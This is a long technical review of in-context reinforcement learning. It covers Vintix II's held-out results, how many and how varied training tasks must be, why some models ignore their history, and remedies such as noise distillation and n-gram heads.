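For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues switched from AD to DPT. The model has 928 million parameters and a context of 4,096 steps. Its training data contains about 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains. They collected the data with the same noise method and used the demonstrator's actions as DPT's labels.

They also had to change how DPT outputs actions. The original version gives a probability to each of a few discrete actions, whereas a robot's action is a list of real numbers. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by swerving left or right. A model that outputs a single bell curve may average the two and drive straight ahead. Vintix II uses flow matching, which can represent both options. Training mixes random noise $x_0$ with the demonstrator's action $a^\star$ in proportion $u$, giving $x_u = (1-u)x_0 + u a^\star$. A small network $v$ then learns the direction from the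 noise to the action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(h, x_u, u) - (a^\star - x_0) \big\|^2$$

The transformer's output, $h$, depends on the current observation and the history. At test time the model draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps from $u = 0$ to $u = 1$. Different noise can lead to a left or a right swerve, so the model still samples from a distribution over actions, as posterior sampling requires.

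The headline results on held-out tasks look strong. Besides the 102% on driving (MetaDrive), Vintix II's prompted scores were 100% on ControlGym (aircraft, cables and other physical systems), 92% on SinerGym (heating and cooling buildings) and 78% on CityLearn (managing buildings' energy). Cold-start scores were similar to prompted ones in eight of the ten domains, but lower in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands.

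The results look different when we sort the 46 held-out tasks by what is new about them. In 26 tasks, only the conditions differ from training. The other 20 require new behaviour. Of the 22 tasks in the four headline domains, 21 change only the conditions. The table shows the number of tasks on which the model's score rounds to 80% or more.

| Domain | What is new | Held-out tasks | 80% or more, cold start | 80% or more, prompted |
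|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | Setpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SinerGym | Weather | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| CityLearn | Month of the year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MetaDrive | Road map or obstacles | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ControlGym | Aircraft or cable model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All changes of conditions | | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Meta-World | Manipulation task | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Bi-DexHands | Two-handed task | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | Puzzle | 6 | 1 | 1 |
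| HumEnv | Pose or movement | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ControlGym | Schrödinger equation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All new behaviours | | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The median cold-start score is 100% on tasks where only the conditions change and 10% on tasks that require new behaviour. With expert prompts, the medians are 100% and about 15%. The 46 tasks do not include the 11 MuJoCo tasks with altered physics, and adding those would widen the gap.

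Some test conditions differ only slightly from those in training. In SinerGym, the training weather was hot or cool, and the test weather was mixed. Two of the four MetaDrive tests, judging by their names, reuse a training map with obstacles added or removed. Some failures also have little to do with novelty. The worst cold-start score in SinerGym, −10%, came from one building in September, and the model did almost as badly on that building's September training tasks.

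The only cold-start success on a new behaviour was a Kinetix puzzle about moving an arm, and the training set contained three other arm puzzles. Polubarov and colleagues chose challenging Kinetix tasks for the test, so it is hard to tell whether failures there came from difficulty or novelty. Kinetix and HumEnv are among the eight domains where cold start did about as well as prompting, but only because both methods scored low.

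Vintix II is clearly better than Vintix at learning new behaviours only when given demonstrations. With them, it beat a prompted Vintix by 63 points on the new Meta-World tasks and by 17 on the new Bi-DexHands tasks. From a cold start, it scored 20% on unlocking the door, 30% on opening the door inward, 0% on bin-picking and −100% on the kettle. Vintix scored higher on unlocking the door, at 47%, but the tests differ because Vintix II trained on far fewer goal positions in Meta-World.

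### New observations and actions

In all of these experiments, the actions had the same format as in training. A standard AD network ends in a layer with one output per action, so a model trained with five actions can't choose a sixth. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2024) that adding an action often means collecting new data and retraining.

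Headless-AD, a model by Sinii and colleagues, has no output layer tied to a fixed set of actions. Instead, each action gets a random vector, the network outputs a vector, and the agent takes the action whose vector is most similar. The random vectors have no fixed meaning, so the model has to learn from the history what each action does. In bandits and a gridworld, it could handle sets of actions that differed from those in training in number, meaning and order. In several set-ups it outperformed models trained for one particular set. These are small problems with discrete actions, so they don't show that the method would work for a robot with new joints.

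Vintix II can't attempt tasks with a new format of observations or actions, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each format it was trained on. The encoder turns observations, actions and rewards into vectors that the transformer can process, and the decoder turns the transformer's output into an action. An untrained encoder would give the transformer meaningless vectors, and training a new encoder and decoder would mean changing weights, which is no longer in-context learning.

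In the held-out Bi-DexHands task of passing an object from hand to hand, an observation has 398 numbers and an action has 40. No training task has this combination, so Polubarov and colleagues couldn't run the model on this task and recorded a score of 0. The shared transformer may have learned something useful for the task, but it had no way to receive the observations.

In 2023, Kirsch and colleagues scrambled the observations and actions with random projections during training so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed format. After training on tasks with a four-legged robot, the model could balance a pole on a cart, which is the most distant transfer in the survey by Moeini and colleagues.

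### How strong is the claim of out-of-distribution generalization?

Moeini and colleagues consider AD a turning point. They describe earlier in-context learners' generalization as limited and hypothesize that those models identified the most similar training task and behaved as if they were in it. They argue that newer models generalize strongly because they run more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms in the forward pass. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this "remarkable generalization" as its starting point.

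Most of the evidence in the survey concerns the easier kinds of novelty. The Darkroom and Watermaze tests use new goals. The MuJoCo tests mainly change the physics or a target such as speed, and the successful Meta-World tests move objects or goals within familiar tasks. For entirely new Procgen games, the survey cites only Raparthy and colleagues, whose model had expert demonstrations. The main exceptions are XLand 2.0, a 3D world with a wide range of generated goals and rules, and the transfer from the four-legged robot to the pole. Moeini and colleagues say nobody yet knows why the newer models generalise better.

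The claim is therefore well supported for new goals and moderate changes in conditions, and for new reward rules in bandits. Vintix II's results contradict it for new behaviours learned from a cold start, and fit the older hypothesis about matching tasks. The model scored −130%, far below random play, on closing a door outward, and its training included closing a door inward. A model that acted out the wrong training task could well score that low, although the score alone doesn't prove this happened.

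Polubarov and colleagues offer a partial defence by citing earlier work, which argues that adapting to the new Meta-World tasks is unrealistic without additional information. All Meta-World tasks use the same 39 observation numbers and four action numbers, so a model that starts with an empty history has little information about which task it faces. If two tasks produced the same histories whatever the agent did, no learner could tell them apart. Meta-World tasks differ in their rewards, so an agent could in principle identify them by exploring, but it might need many episodes to find an informative reward.

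The prompted scores test this defence, because expert demonstrations supply much of the missing information. With demonstrations, the score rose from 60% to 100% on locking a door, from 20% to 90% on unlocking one, from 10% to 100% on inserting an object by hand, and from −450% to 100% on the Schrödinger task. Missing information is a good explanation for these four failures. But 14 of the 19 new behaviours that Vintix II could attempt stayed below 80% even with demonstrations. The model scored 0% on picking objects from a bin and on closing a box after up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations.

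## How many and how varied must the training tasks be?

Even after training on 209 tasks, Vintix II almost never learned new behaviours from a cold start. On simpler problems, models have usually needed thousands of training tasks before they could learn unfamiliar ones. The training tasks must also differ enough from one another, because thousands of near-copies can be no more useful than a handful of varied tasks.

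### Storing tasks or learning a procedure

A model can do well on its training tasks in two ways. It can store them all in its weights and use the history only to recognise which one it faces, or it can carry a procedure that works for any task of the same kind. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$. Both predict the next item $x$ from the history $h$ by averaging over tasks $\tau$:

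$$M(x \mid h) = \sum_{\tau \,\in\, \text{training set}} P(\tau \mid h)\, P(x \mid \tau), \qquad G(x \mid h) = \int_{\text{all } \tau} P(\tau \mid h)\, P(x \mid \tau)\, d\tau$$

One of their test problems is predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose the two training urns were 20% and 80% red, and the model is then given 52 red and 48 blue draws from a new urn that is half red. The memorizing predictor computes its answer as if the new urn were one of the two training urns. The four extra red balls make the 80% urn 256 times as likely as the other, so it gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalizing predictor starts with every proportion of red equally likely and gives 0.52.

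On a familiar urn, the memorizing predictor does better. After three reds in four draws from the 80% urn, it gives red a probability of 0.76, while the generalizing predictor gives 0.67. Both get more accurate as the history grows, so improvement on training tasks doesn't show which of the two a model has learned.

With a finite list of training tasks, the best possible DPT model is a memorizing predictor, so a network that generalises falls short of the lowest possible training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain why this happens with a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds that the network acts as the memorizing predictor are

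$$\log \frac{P(M)}{P(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the experiments.

With few tasks, the list is short, so $\Delta C$ is small. Knowing the list also narrows the possibilities a great deal, so $\Delta L$ is large. Both favour storage. As tasks are added, the list gets longer and knowing it helps less, because the stored tasks begin to fill the space of possible ones. More training favours storage, because $N$ multiplies only the accuracy term, so a model can generalise early in training and lose the ability later.

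The equation fits small transformers closely (a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for predictions in linear regression). But Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, and they acknowledge that this may not reflect how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

### Thresholds in supervised learning

The effect is easiest to measure in supervised learning, where the context contains examples with correct answers. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, 2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with random projections and shuffling the labels.

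When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them and didn't improve as it read more examples. With more training tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks it had trained on. It learned new tasks only when it had trained on at least 8,192. It could then learn to classify pictures of clothing, with 62% accuracy after 99 examples, although it had trained only on digits. On CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, it reached 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

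In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the threshold number of training tasks in linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, and the model had to predict an output from up to 16 noisy examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like a predictor that had memorized those tasks, and it did badly on new ones.

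The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more data per task moved the model towards memorizing, while above it, more data moved the model towards ridge regression, the generalizing predictor for this problem. The threshold for a smaller transformer was near 2,900, so these numbers don't transfer from one model to another.

Researchers disagree about whether a model above the threshold can still end up memorizing its training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their model drifted slowly towards the memorizing predictor as training continued. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from random Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds, which could reconcile the findings.

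Below the lower threshold, the model memorizes the chains. Between the two thresholds, it generalizes for a while and then memorizes. They propose that above the upper threshold, it can't store the chains reliably and generalizes indefinitely. The temporary phase lengthens roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving that distance makes the phase last about four times as long. A short training run could easily make temporary generalization look permanent.

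### Count, spread and balance

These experiments changed the number of tasks but drew them all from the same distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also changed how far apart the tasks were. The tasks were linear functions with ten weights, and each set of weights was a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A half-angle of 90° makes the cap a hemisphere, and 180° makes it the whole sphere.

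They trained 480 models with 4 to 2,048 tasks and caps of 15° to 180°, then tested them both near the centre of the cap and near the opposite pole. Three regimes appeared:

- With too few tasks for the size of the cap, the model fitted its training tasks and failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many tasks in a narrow cap, it learned new tasks inside the cap but failed near the opposite pole.
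- With many tasks in a wide cap, it learned tasks everywhere on the sphere.

Models began learning tasks everywhere on the sphere when the training cap reached about 120°, or 135° with noisy data. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere, so this is less impressive than it sounds. However, the transition stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%, so coverage alone can't explain it. Specialised models did beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside their caps when the context was short.

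Generalization also depends on the shape of the training distribution. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* that a simplified transformer trained on regression tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces can learn to handle the directions between them, even though those directions had zero probability in training. Training on tasks from a single Gaussian distribution does not have this effect.

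All of these are prediction tasks without exploration. The model's predictions don't affect which examples it sees, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find informative evidence through its own actions. We therefore can't infer from the thresholds how many tasks a reinforcement learner needs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, study a setting closer to reinforcement learning. They train world models, which predict what an agent will observe after each action but still have no rewards and choose no actions. One experiment varied the gravity, masses and pole length of cart-poles, in which a moving cart balances a pole. A model trained on 16 widely varied cart-poles performed about as well as one trained on 8,000 that were similar to one another. Both did much worse than a model trained on 8,000 widely varied cart-poles.

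Their theory explains why spread matters. The error of a model that only recognises stored environments depends on how far the new environment is from the closest stored one, and no amount of context removes it. For a model that learns the environment from the context, the error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the context's length.

The same trade-off appeared in mazes. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained one model on 128 mazes and another on 32,000, with the same total number of video frames. After 10,000 steps of context, the 128-maze model predicted the next image slightly better than the other model in familiar mazes (26.0 against 25.1 decibels of image quality) but clearly worse in new ones (21.5 against 24.7).

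A training set can have many varied tasks and still be unbalanced. If the same action is best in most of them, the model can learn to prefer that action regardless of the history. Kirsch and colleagues avoided a similar problem by shuffling the labels uniformly, so that no label was more likely than another to be correct across tasks.

### Half a million random tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers seldom have thousands of ready-made tasks. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, therefore built a generator, AnyMDP, and trained a model called OmniRL on its output. AnyMDP's tasks are tabular, which means that each state is simply a number with no further description. It makes a task as follows:

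1. It ranks the states at random from least to most valuable. The agent starts near the bottom, and any goal is at the top. Other states may be pitfalls that end the episode.
2. It draws random transition probabilities within limits. One step can climb at most about a quarter of the ranking, and random actions in the upper states lead downwards more than half the time.
3. It divides these transitions among the actions, so that each action tends to lead to different states.
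4. It draws rewards and computes the optimal policy. It rejects the rewards if the top state is not valuable enough compared with the starting states, and rejects the whole task if the optimal policy stays in too few states.

The average reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ is

$$\mu(s,a,s') = r_1(s') + r_2(s,a) + v(s) - v(s')$$

Here $r_1$ rewards the agent for reaching higher-ranked states, and $r_2$ is a random bonus or penalty for the action. The $v$ terms are also random, but they largely cancel along a path, so they make immediate rewards misleading without changing the total much. When an agent acts at random, its chance of being in a state falls exponentially with the state's rank, so it has to build on partial success to reach the highest-ranked states.

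The main training set had 512,000 tasks with 16 to 128 states and five actions. Each task had one history of 12,000 steps, about 6 billion steps in total. Seven kinds of policy, from random to optimal, produced the histories, and the model learned to predict the optimal action at every step.

In a test with longer histories, OmniRL's loss began to rise after about 80,000 steps. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore added a second training stage with histories of 512,000 steps, but it used only 12,000 tasks, so OmniRL never trained on half a million tasks with histories that long.

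The researchers studied the number of tasks separately, on problems with 16 states. They used four training sets of 128,000 histories each, with the number of tasks ranging from 100 to 128,000 across the sets. The table shows how much the loss fell as the context grew, relative to the loss with no context. Some values are lower limits because the researchers stopped training when performance on unseen tasks got worse.

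| | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 128,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in loss, training tasks | over 81.0% | over 65.4% | at least 86.6% | at least 84.5% |
| Largest fall in loss, unseen tasks | 17.9% | 38.0% | 84.4% | at least 84.8% |
| Context steps for an 80% fall, training tasks | 880 | not reached | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Context steps for an 80% fall, unseen tasks | not reached | not reached | 3,900 | 5,100 |
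| Training iteration with the best result on unseen tasks | 2,000 | 14,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 or later |

Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that general learning needs at least 10,000 tasks, but the change in their experiments came somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, for this model and size of task. The total number of histories was fixed, so the 100-task set repeated each task about 1,280 times, and this repetition may account for part of the difference.

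Models trained on more tasks adapted more slowly. On training tasks, reducing the loss by 80% took almost six times as many steps with 128,000 tasks as with 100. On unseen tasks, increasing the number of training tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 raised the number of steps by about 30% and barely changed the final result. The extra tasks may have made generalisation last longer, since the 10,000-task model got worse on unseen tasks after iteration 72,000, while the 128,000-task model was still at its best when training ended.

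Wang, Shao and colleagues argue that models need longer contexts to generalise. They recommend judging models by their performance late in a long run, because a short test on familiar tasks would favour the model that had memorised them. The table measures predictions on recorded histories, so it shows how well the models use evidence but not how well they gather it.

### Do random tasks resemble real ones?

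When OmniRL was tested on tasks from outside the generator, it started with no data about the task and had to gather its own. The table compares it with a version trained on Garnet tasks, which come from an older random generator, and with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns each task from scratch. For each learner, the table gives the best normalised score within 10,000 episodes and the number of episodes needed to get within about 1% of that score.

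| Environment | OmniRL | Garnet-trained version | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom, 10 by 10 | 91.7% (100 episodes) | 75.6% (280) | 89% (1,700) |
| CliffWalking (reach a goal beside a cliff) | 100% (65) | 63% (300) | 100% (35) |
| FrozenLake (cross slippery ice with holes) | 79.5% (245) | 31.3% (800) | 96% (10,000) |
| Pendulum (swing a pole upright) | 73.4% (165) | 0% | 90.2% (10,000) |

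None of these environments was in OmniRL's training data, so its success is evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar dynamics and rewards without demonstrations, which Vintix II mostly failed to do. But these problems are far smaller than controlling a robot hand, and the researchers adapted them to the model. They divided the pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into 60 states. They also changed the rewards in several environments and found these changes important for OmniRL to work. Their Darkroom rewards must differ from the standard ones, which never give a negative return, because a random policy earned about −15 per episode in the 10-by-10 room.

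The Garnet results show that randomness alone isn't enough. Garnet tasks have no terminal states, and random play reaches their states much more evenly than it does in AnyMDP tasks. AnyMDP makes valuable states hard to reach, and Wang, Shao and colleagues found the same pattern in the human-designed environments they examined. This resemblance plausibly explains why OmniRL transfers better.

Tabular tasks still lack much of the structure of the physical world. AnyMDP numbers its states at random, so what happens in state 17 doesn't help predict what happens in state 18. In a real room, moving right has much the same effect almost everywhere, and a learner that can use this regularity needs far less experience. Kirsch and colleagues had already remarked that it is hard to generate tasks that are both diverse and structured like real ones. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already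 Be A Thing* (2026) argues that the field still has no distribution of tasks that makes pretraining useful for arbitrary MDPs.

Robot data gives a more direct comparison. *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a model trained only on random MDPs, bandits and linear dynamical systems (in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action). In a simulator of moving agents, this synthetic-data model had an accuracy of 0.55 on environments where a model trained on those environments reached 0.83, but it did better than that model on held-out environments. Linear systems were the most useful of the three kinds of synthetic task, perhaps because nearby states behave alike in them, as they often do in robots. The model trained on real robot data did very well on its own training datasets but no better than chance on the other robot datasets.

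## Why do some models ignore their history and repeat one policy?

A model may ignore its history even after training on thousands of varied tasks. Some models play every episode the same way, well or badly, whatever rewards they receive. Their learning curves are flat, as those of AD and DPT were in the cooperative cooking game. One cause is training on too few tasks, which the model memorises, but there are several others, and they need different remedies.

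### Expert play contains no search

The first evidence came from expert distillation, the control experiment in which Laskin and colleagues trained a model only on expert play. The model's returns stayed flat even though it had the same long context as AD, so a short memory can't explain the failure. On ten-armed bandits, it did better than random guessing when the reward pattern was familiar, but it did not learn reliably, whereas AD and RL² did.

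In Darkroom, no goal in the 9-by-9 room is more than eight moves from the centre, so an optimal expert always has a reward by step 8. If a model trained on that expert's data goes eight steps without a reward, its history is one that never occurs in the training data, and the loss does not constrain what it does next. Laskin and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why some models ignore their history and repeat one policy.

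Models trained on expert data also learn to treat past actions as evidence of where the goal is. An expert's first move is to the right only if the goal lies to the right. After moving right by chance, the model therefore predicts more moves to the right, although it has learned nothing about the goal.

Expert distillation improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode in a random cell. The agent therefore sometimes starts near the key and finds it without searching.

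Near-expert data is not always harmful. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, trained AD on only the last third of each learning history, when play was close to optimal. With enough training goals, AD was competitive with the alternatives they tested, possibly because the source algorithm was still making some exploratory moves at that stage. AD did much worse when trained on the first third, never scoring above 40% of the expert's level.

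### Improvement too slow to show in the window

Training on learning histories can also fail to teach a model to improve its policy if the improvement within each context window is too small. Suppose a source algorithm takes 2,000 episodes to raise its Darkroom return steadily from 0 to 16. From the first to the last episode of a four-episode window, the expected return rises by only 0.024, which is too little to distinguish from the normal variation between episodes. Predicting that the policy will stay the same then barely increases the model's training loss.

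Laskin and colleagues found that AD needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. In another experiment, they kept only every tenth episode of each learning history, which made the improvement between neighbouring episodes about ten times as large. The resulting model learned faster than its source algorithm.

In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that Vintix later used, which replaces learning histories with demonstrations whose noise gradually falls. This let them directly control how quickly the demonstrations improve. In Key-to-Door, they spread the same fall in noise over 200 to 10,000 episodes per goal, and the model did best at 2,000. They suggest that a faster schedule contains too little exploration and a slower one makes the improvement hard to detect.

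But even at the best pace, the probability of a random action fell by only about 0.001 over four 40-step episodes, so visible improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the demonstrator in this gridworld knew where the key and door were, the model had to infer the task to predict the demonstrator's actions, much as DPT does.

### Tasks that the first observation reveals

If the first observation identifies the task, the history adds no further information about it, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring the history. Laskin and colleagues avoided Atari games and the standard OpenAI Gym environments partly for this reason.

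Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language-model agents in *Connect the Dots*: if an agent can get full reward on each training task from scratch, training may teach it only to solve tasks one at a time. They therefore built FrozenLake-Obscure, in which the agent crosses a grid with holes using four actions. For each environment, the researchers shuffle which action moves the agent in which of the four directions, and they don't reveal the mapping. The agent solves several tasks in the same environment and writes notes for itself between them.

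Hiding the assignment made the history useful to an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate from 18% to about 45% without notes, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth task in a sequence, when it had notes from the first three.

### One action that is usually right

Suppose each task has two actions, where the right one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the first action is right in 90% of tasks. A model that always chooses the first action gets an average reward of 0.9. Perfect use of the history would raise the average to 1, so reading it can add at most 0.1. If each action were right in half of the tasks, reading the history could add 0.5.

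Task imbalance does less to weaken the incentive to use the history under an imitation loss. A model that ignores the history and predicts action 1 with probability 0.9 has a log loss of 0.33 per action, compared with 0.69 when the tasks are balanced. Knowing the task would reduce the loss to zero in both cases.

An appendix to *Connect the Dots* analyses how this affects training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that follows them. The context is a pair of payoffs, $z = (0.6, 0.4)$ with probability $\rho$ and $z = (0.4, 0.6)$ otherwise. The policy has four parameters:

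$$P(\text{action 1} \mid z) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The $w$ terms depend on the context, while the $b$ terms favour one action equally in both contexts. When training starts from zero, $b_1$ grows at $0.05(2\rho - 1)$ and $b_2$ falls at the same rate.

When tasks are balanced ($\rho = 0.5$), the $b$ terms stay at zero, and the policy learns to choose the better action in each context. At $\rho = 0.8$, the $b$ terms quickly dominate, and the policy chooses action 1 in both contexts. This earns 0.56 on average, while a policy that used the context would earn 0.6.

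Chen, Shi and colleagues prove that this collapse is temporary as long as both contexts occur in training and nothing limits the size of the parameters, but learning slows drastically once the policy is confident. At their learning rate, the equations imply that recovery takes tens of thousands of updates at $\rho = 0.6$ and more than a quadrillion at $\rho = 0.8$. In their run at $\rho = 0.8$, the policy was still ignoring the less common context after 800,000 updates.

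The collapse can be permanent with weight decay, a common penalty that keeps parameters small. Policies trained at $\rho = 0.4$, 0.5 or 0.6 used the context, but those trained at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, strongly favoured the same action in both contexts.

These thresholds will not carry over to large networks. The toy policy has direct access to the payoffs, while a real learner first has to discover them through exploration. This delays the benefit of reading the history, so collapse may well happen more easily in practice.

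### Copying recent actions

A model trained by imitation can also lower its loss by repeating actions from its context. If the source policy changes slowly, its last action in a state is a good prediction of its next action there, so the model can predict well without using the rewards. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that transformers learn simple patterns first and that in-context learning can fade as training continues.

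The clearest measurements of copying come from language models. Kwon and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model a programming problem and ten earlier attempts at it, without rewards. Of the model's new programs, 34.3% had the same structure as one of those attempts, compared with 16.3% when the model saw only the problem.

Showing the model the attempts made it copy the worst one more than the best one. The rate at which it reproduced the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while the rate for the best rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding the true rewards changed these rates to 2.5% and 3.0%, respectively. The rewards helped, but the model still reproduced the worst attempt more than three times as often as it would have without seeing it. An agent that copies like this can get stuck repeating whatever it did in its first few episodes.

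### Testing whether the history matters

Researchers can detect these failures by changing only the context. Suppose an agent has played several episodes of Darkroom. The table shows what should happen in the next episode after each change.

| Change to the context | Model that learns from rewards | Model with a fixed policy | Model that copies actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble the rewards | Plays worse | No change | No change |
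| Swap in a history from a room with a different goal | Goes to the wrong goal | No change | Repeats the wrong route |
| Empty the context | Has to search again | No change | Has no route to copy |

*PARL* (2025) uses language models as reinforcement learning agents and includes two of these tests, comparing the full history with a history containing random rewards and with no history.

Kwon and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on 360 combinations of a language model and a programming problem. Each model saw the same five earlier attempts with true, random or flipped rewards. In 213 cases, the attempts with true rewards did not improve on an empty context. In 133, they helped, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well. True rewards worked best in only the remaining 14.

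This count probably understates the effect of rewards. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards should still have scored highest by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases with an improvement, or about 49. They did so in only 14, which suggests that ties were common, for example because a model solved the problem every time under all three conditions. The study counts a tie as evidence that rewards don't matter. A language model can also often tell whether a program is correct without a reward.

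*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards did affect a model's decisions in a task that gave it little other information. GPT-6 Astra had to choose among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier, based on 24 earlier choices and their scores. Swapping scores between choices changed its decisions, but moving intact choice–score pairs within the record did not. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, the researchers ran every condition twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical runs.

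Therefore, not all language models ignore rewards. Kwon and colleagues used smaller, older models and a different kind of task, so the two studies don't show which difference matters.

Xu and colleagues also show that comparing a model's choices with the original history and with an empty one can fail to reveal that the model is wrongly sensitive to the order of its records. They trained five pairs of small networks to choose the action with the highest total score. The two networks in each pair matched each other's choices both when given the original histories and when given none. But reordering the records, which leaves every total unchanged, altered 54% to 80% of one network's choices and none of the other's.

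### Better training histories

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues introduced noise distillation, which produces training data in which play improves over time. It works even with an imperfect demonstrator. When they left some noise in the demonstrator's best play, its return averaged 6.36 in Darkroom, while the trained model reached 14.08 on held-out goals. The model also outperformed the demonstrator in Key-to-Door, with a return of 1.74 compared with 1.0 (the maximum is 2), and in Watermaze, with 0.92 compared with 0.52.

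A model can beat its demonstrator because a noisy demonstrator still makes the right move more often than any other. Once the model has inferred the goal, it can leave out much of the noise by choosing the most probable action. But when the demonstrator reached only 15% of the maximum in Key-to-Door, it seldom opened the door, and the model learned only to find the key.

Plain AD needs a learning algorithm for each training task, whereas noise distillation needs a policy that can already perform the task. The researchers wrote a policy that knew the goal for the gridworlds, but they still had to train one by reinforcement learning for Watermaze.

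Noise distillation doesn't always beat plain AD. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested both on Minigrid, a set of gridworlds with walls, doors and objects. On three types of task, AD's average returns were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.91, while noise distillation's were 0.15, 0.14 and 0.22. Both were baselines for a new method, so the difference may partly reflect how the researchers set them up.

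Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep real learning histories but select the more useful ones. They give each history an improvement score:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{mean return} + (\text{highest return} - \text{lowest return})}{2 \times \text{maximum return for the task}}$$

If the maximum return is 10, a history that climbs from 0 to 10 with a mean of 7 scores 0.85. Constant expert play scores 0.5, and constant poor play with a return of 1 scores 0.05. The formula therefore favours the history that shows learning over both constant ones. The researchers add a stability score, which is lower when the average drop in return from one episode to the next is larger. They then resample the histories for each task so that higher-scoring ones are more likely to be selected.

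Filtering raised AD's mean test return by 8.8% on average across four gridworlds. When random play made up 30% of the training histories, the average gain was 27.8%, but most of that came from a 90.7% gain in Darkroom. The other three gains averaged about 7%. Changes in mean return don't show whether any flat curves began to rise.

The method needs an estimate of the maximum return and several histories per task to choose from. The researchers collected 100 histories for each task.

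### Changing the network or the objective

N-gram heads make it easier for a transformer to use its history. An ordinary transformer has to learn to look back to earlier visits to the same state. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues build in this operation with a special attention layer that finds where the most recent steps occurred earlier in the context and passes on what came next.

In Darkroom, with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories, it took just over 20 random combinations of training settings to find a near-optimal version of the new model, compared with more than 400 for plain AD. In Key-to-Door, with only 100 training goals, the new model came close to optimal performance, while AD levelled off well below that. Neither model could generalise from ten Darkroom goals.

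They also report needing 27 times less data than Laskin and colleagues, but this compares their 7.5 million steps with the 204.8 million that the original source algorithm generated. Laskin and colleagues trained AD on only every tenth episode, or about 20 million steps, so the reduction in training data is closer to a factor of three.

N-gram heads need observations that can match exactly. For images, a separately trained network first converted each picture into a 4-by-4 grid of codes, and two pictures matched only when all 16 codes agreed. The experiments did not include continuous measurements such as a robot's joint angles. Poor matching seems harmless, since a model with scrambled matches scored 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 of a model without the n-gram layer.

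A more fundamental change is to train for high return instead of imitation. Tarasov and colleagues kept AD's transformer but trained it to estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. The agent takes the action with the highest value. This can work even if no single training episode was good, because the model can combine the useful parts of several episodes.

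Across the gridworld datasets, the best of three value-based methods scored 28.8% higher than Algorithm Distillation (AD) on held-out goals. On a small dataset from XLand-MiniGrid, where the rules vary between tasks, the three methods scored 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 0.22 for AD. They also depended less than AD on having several histories for each goal.

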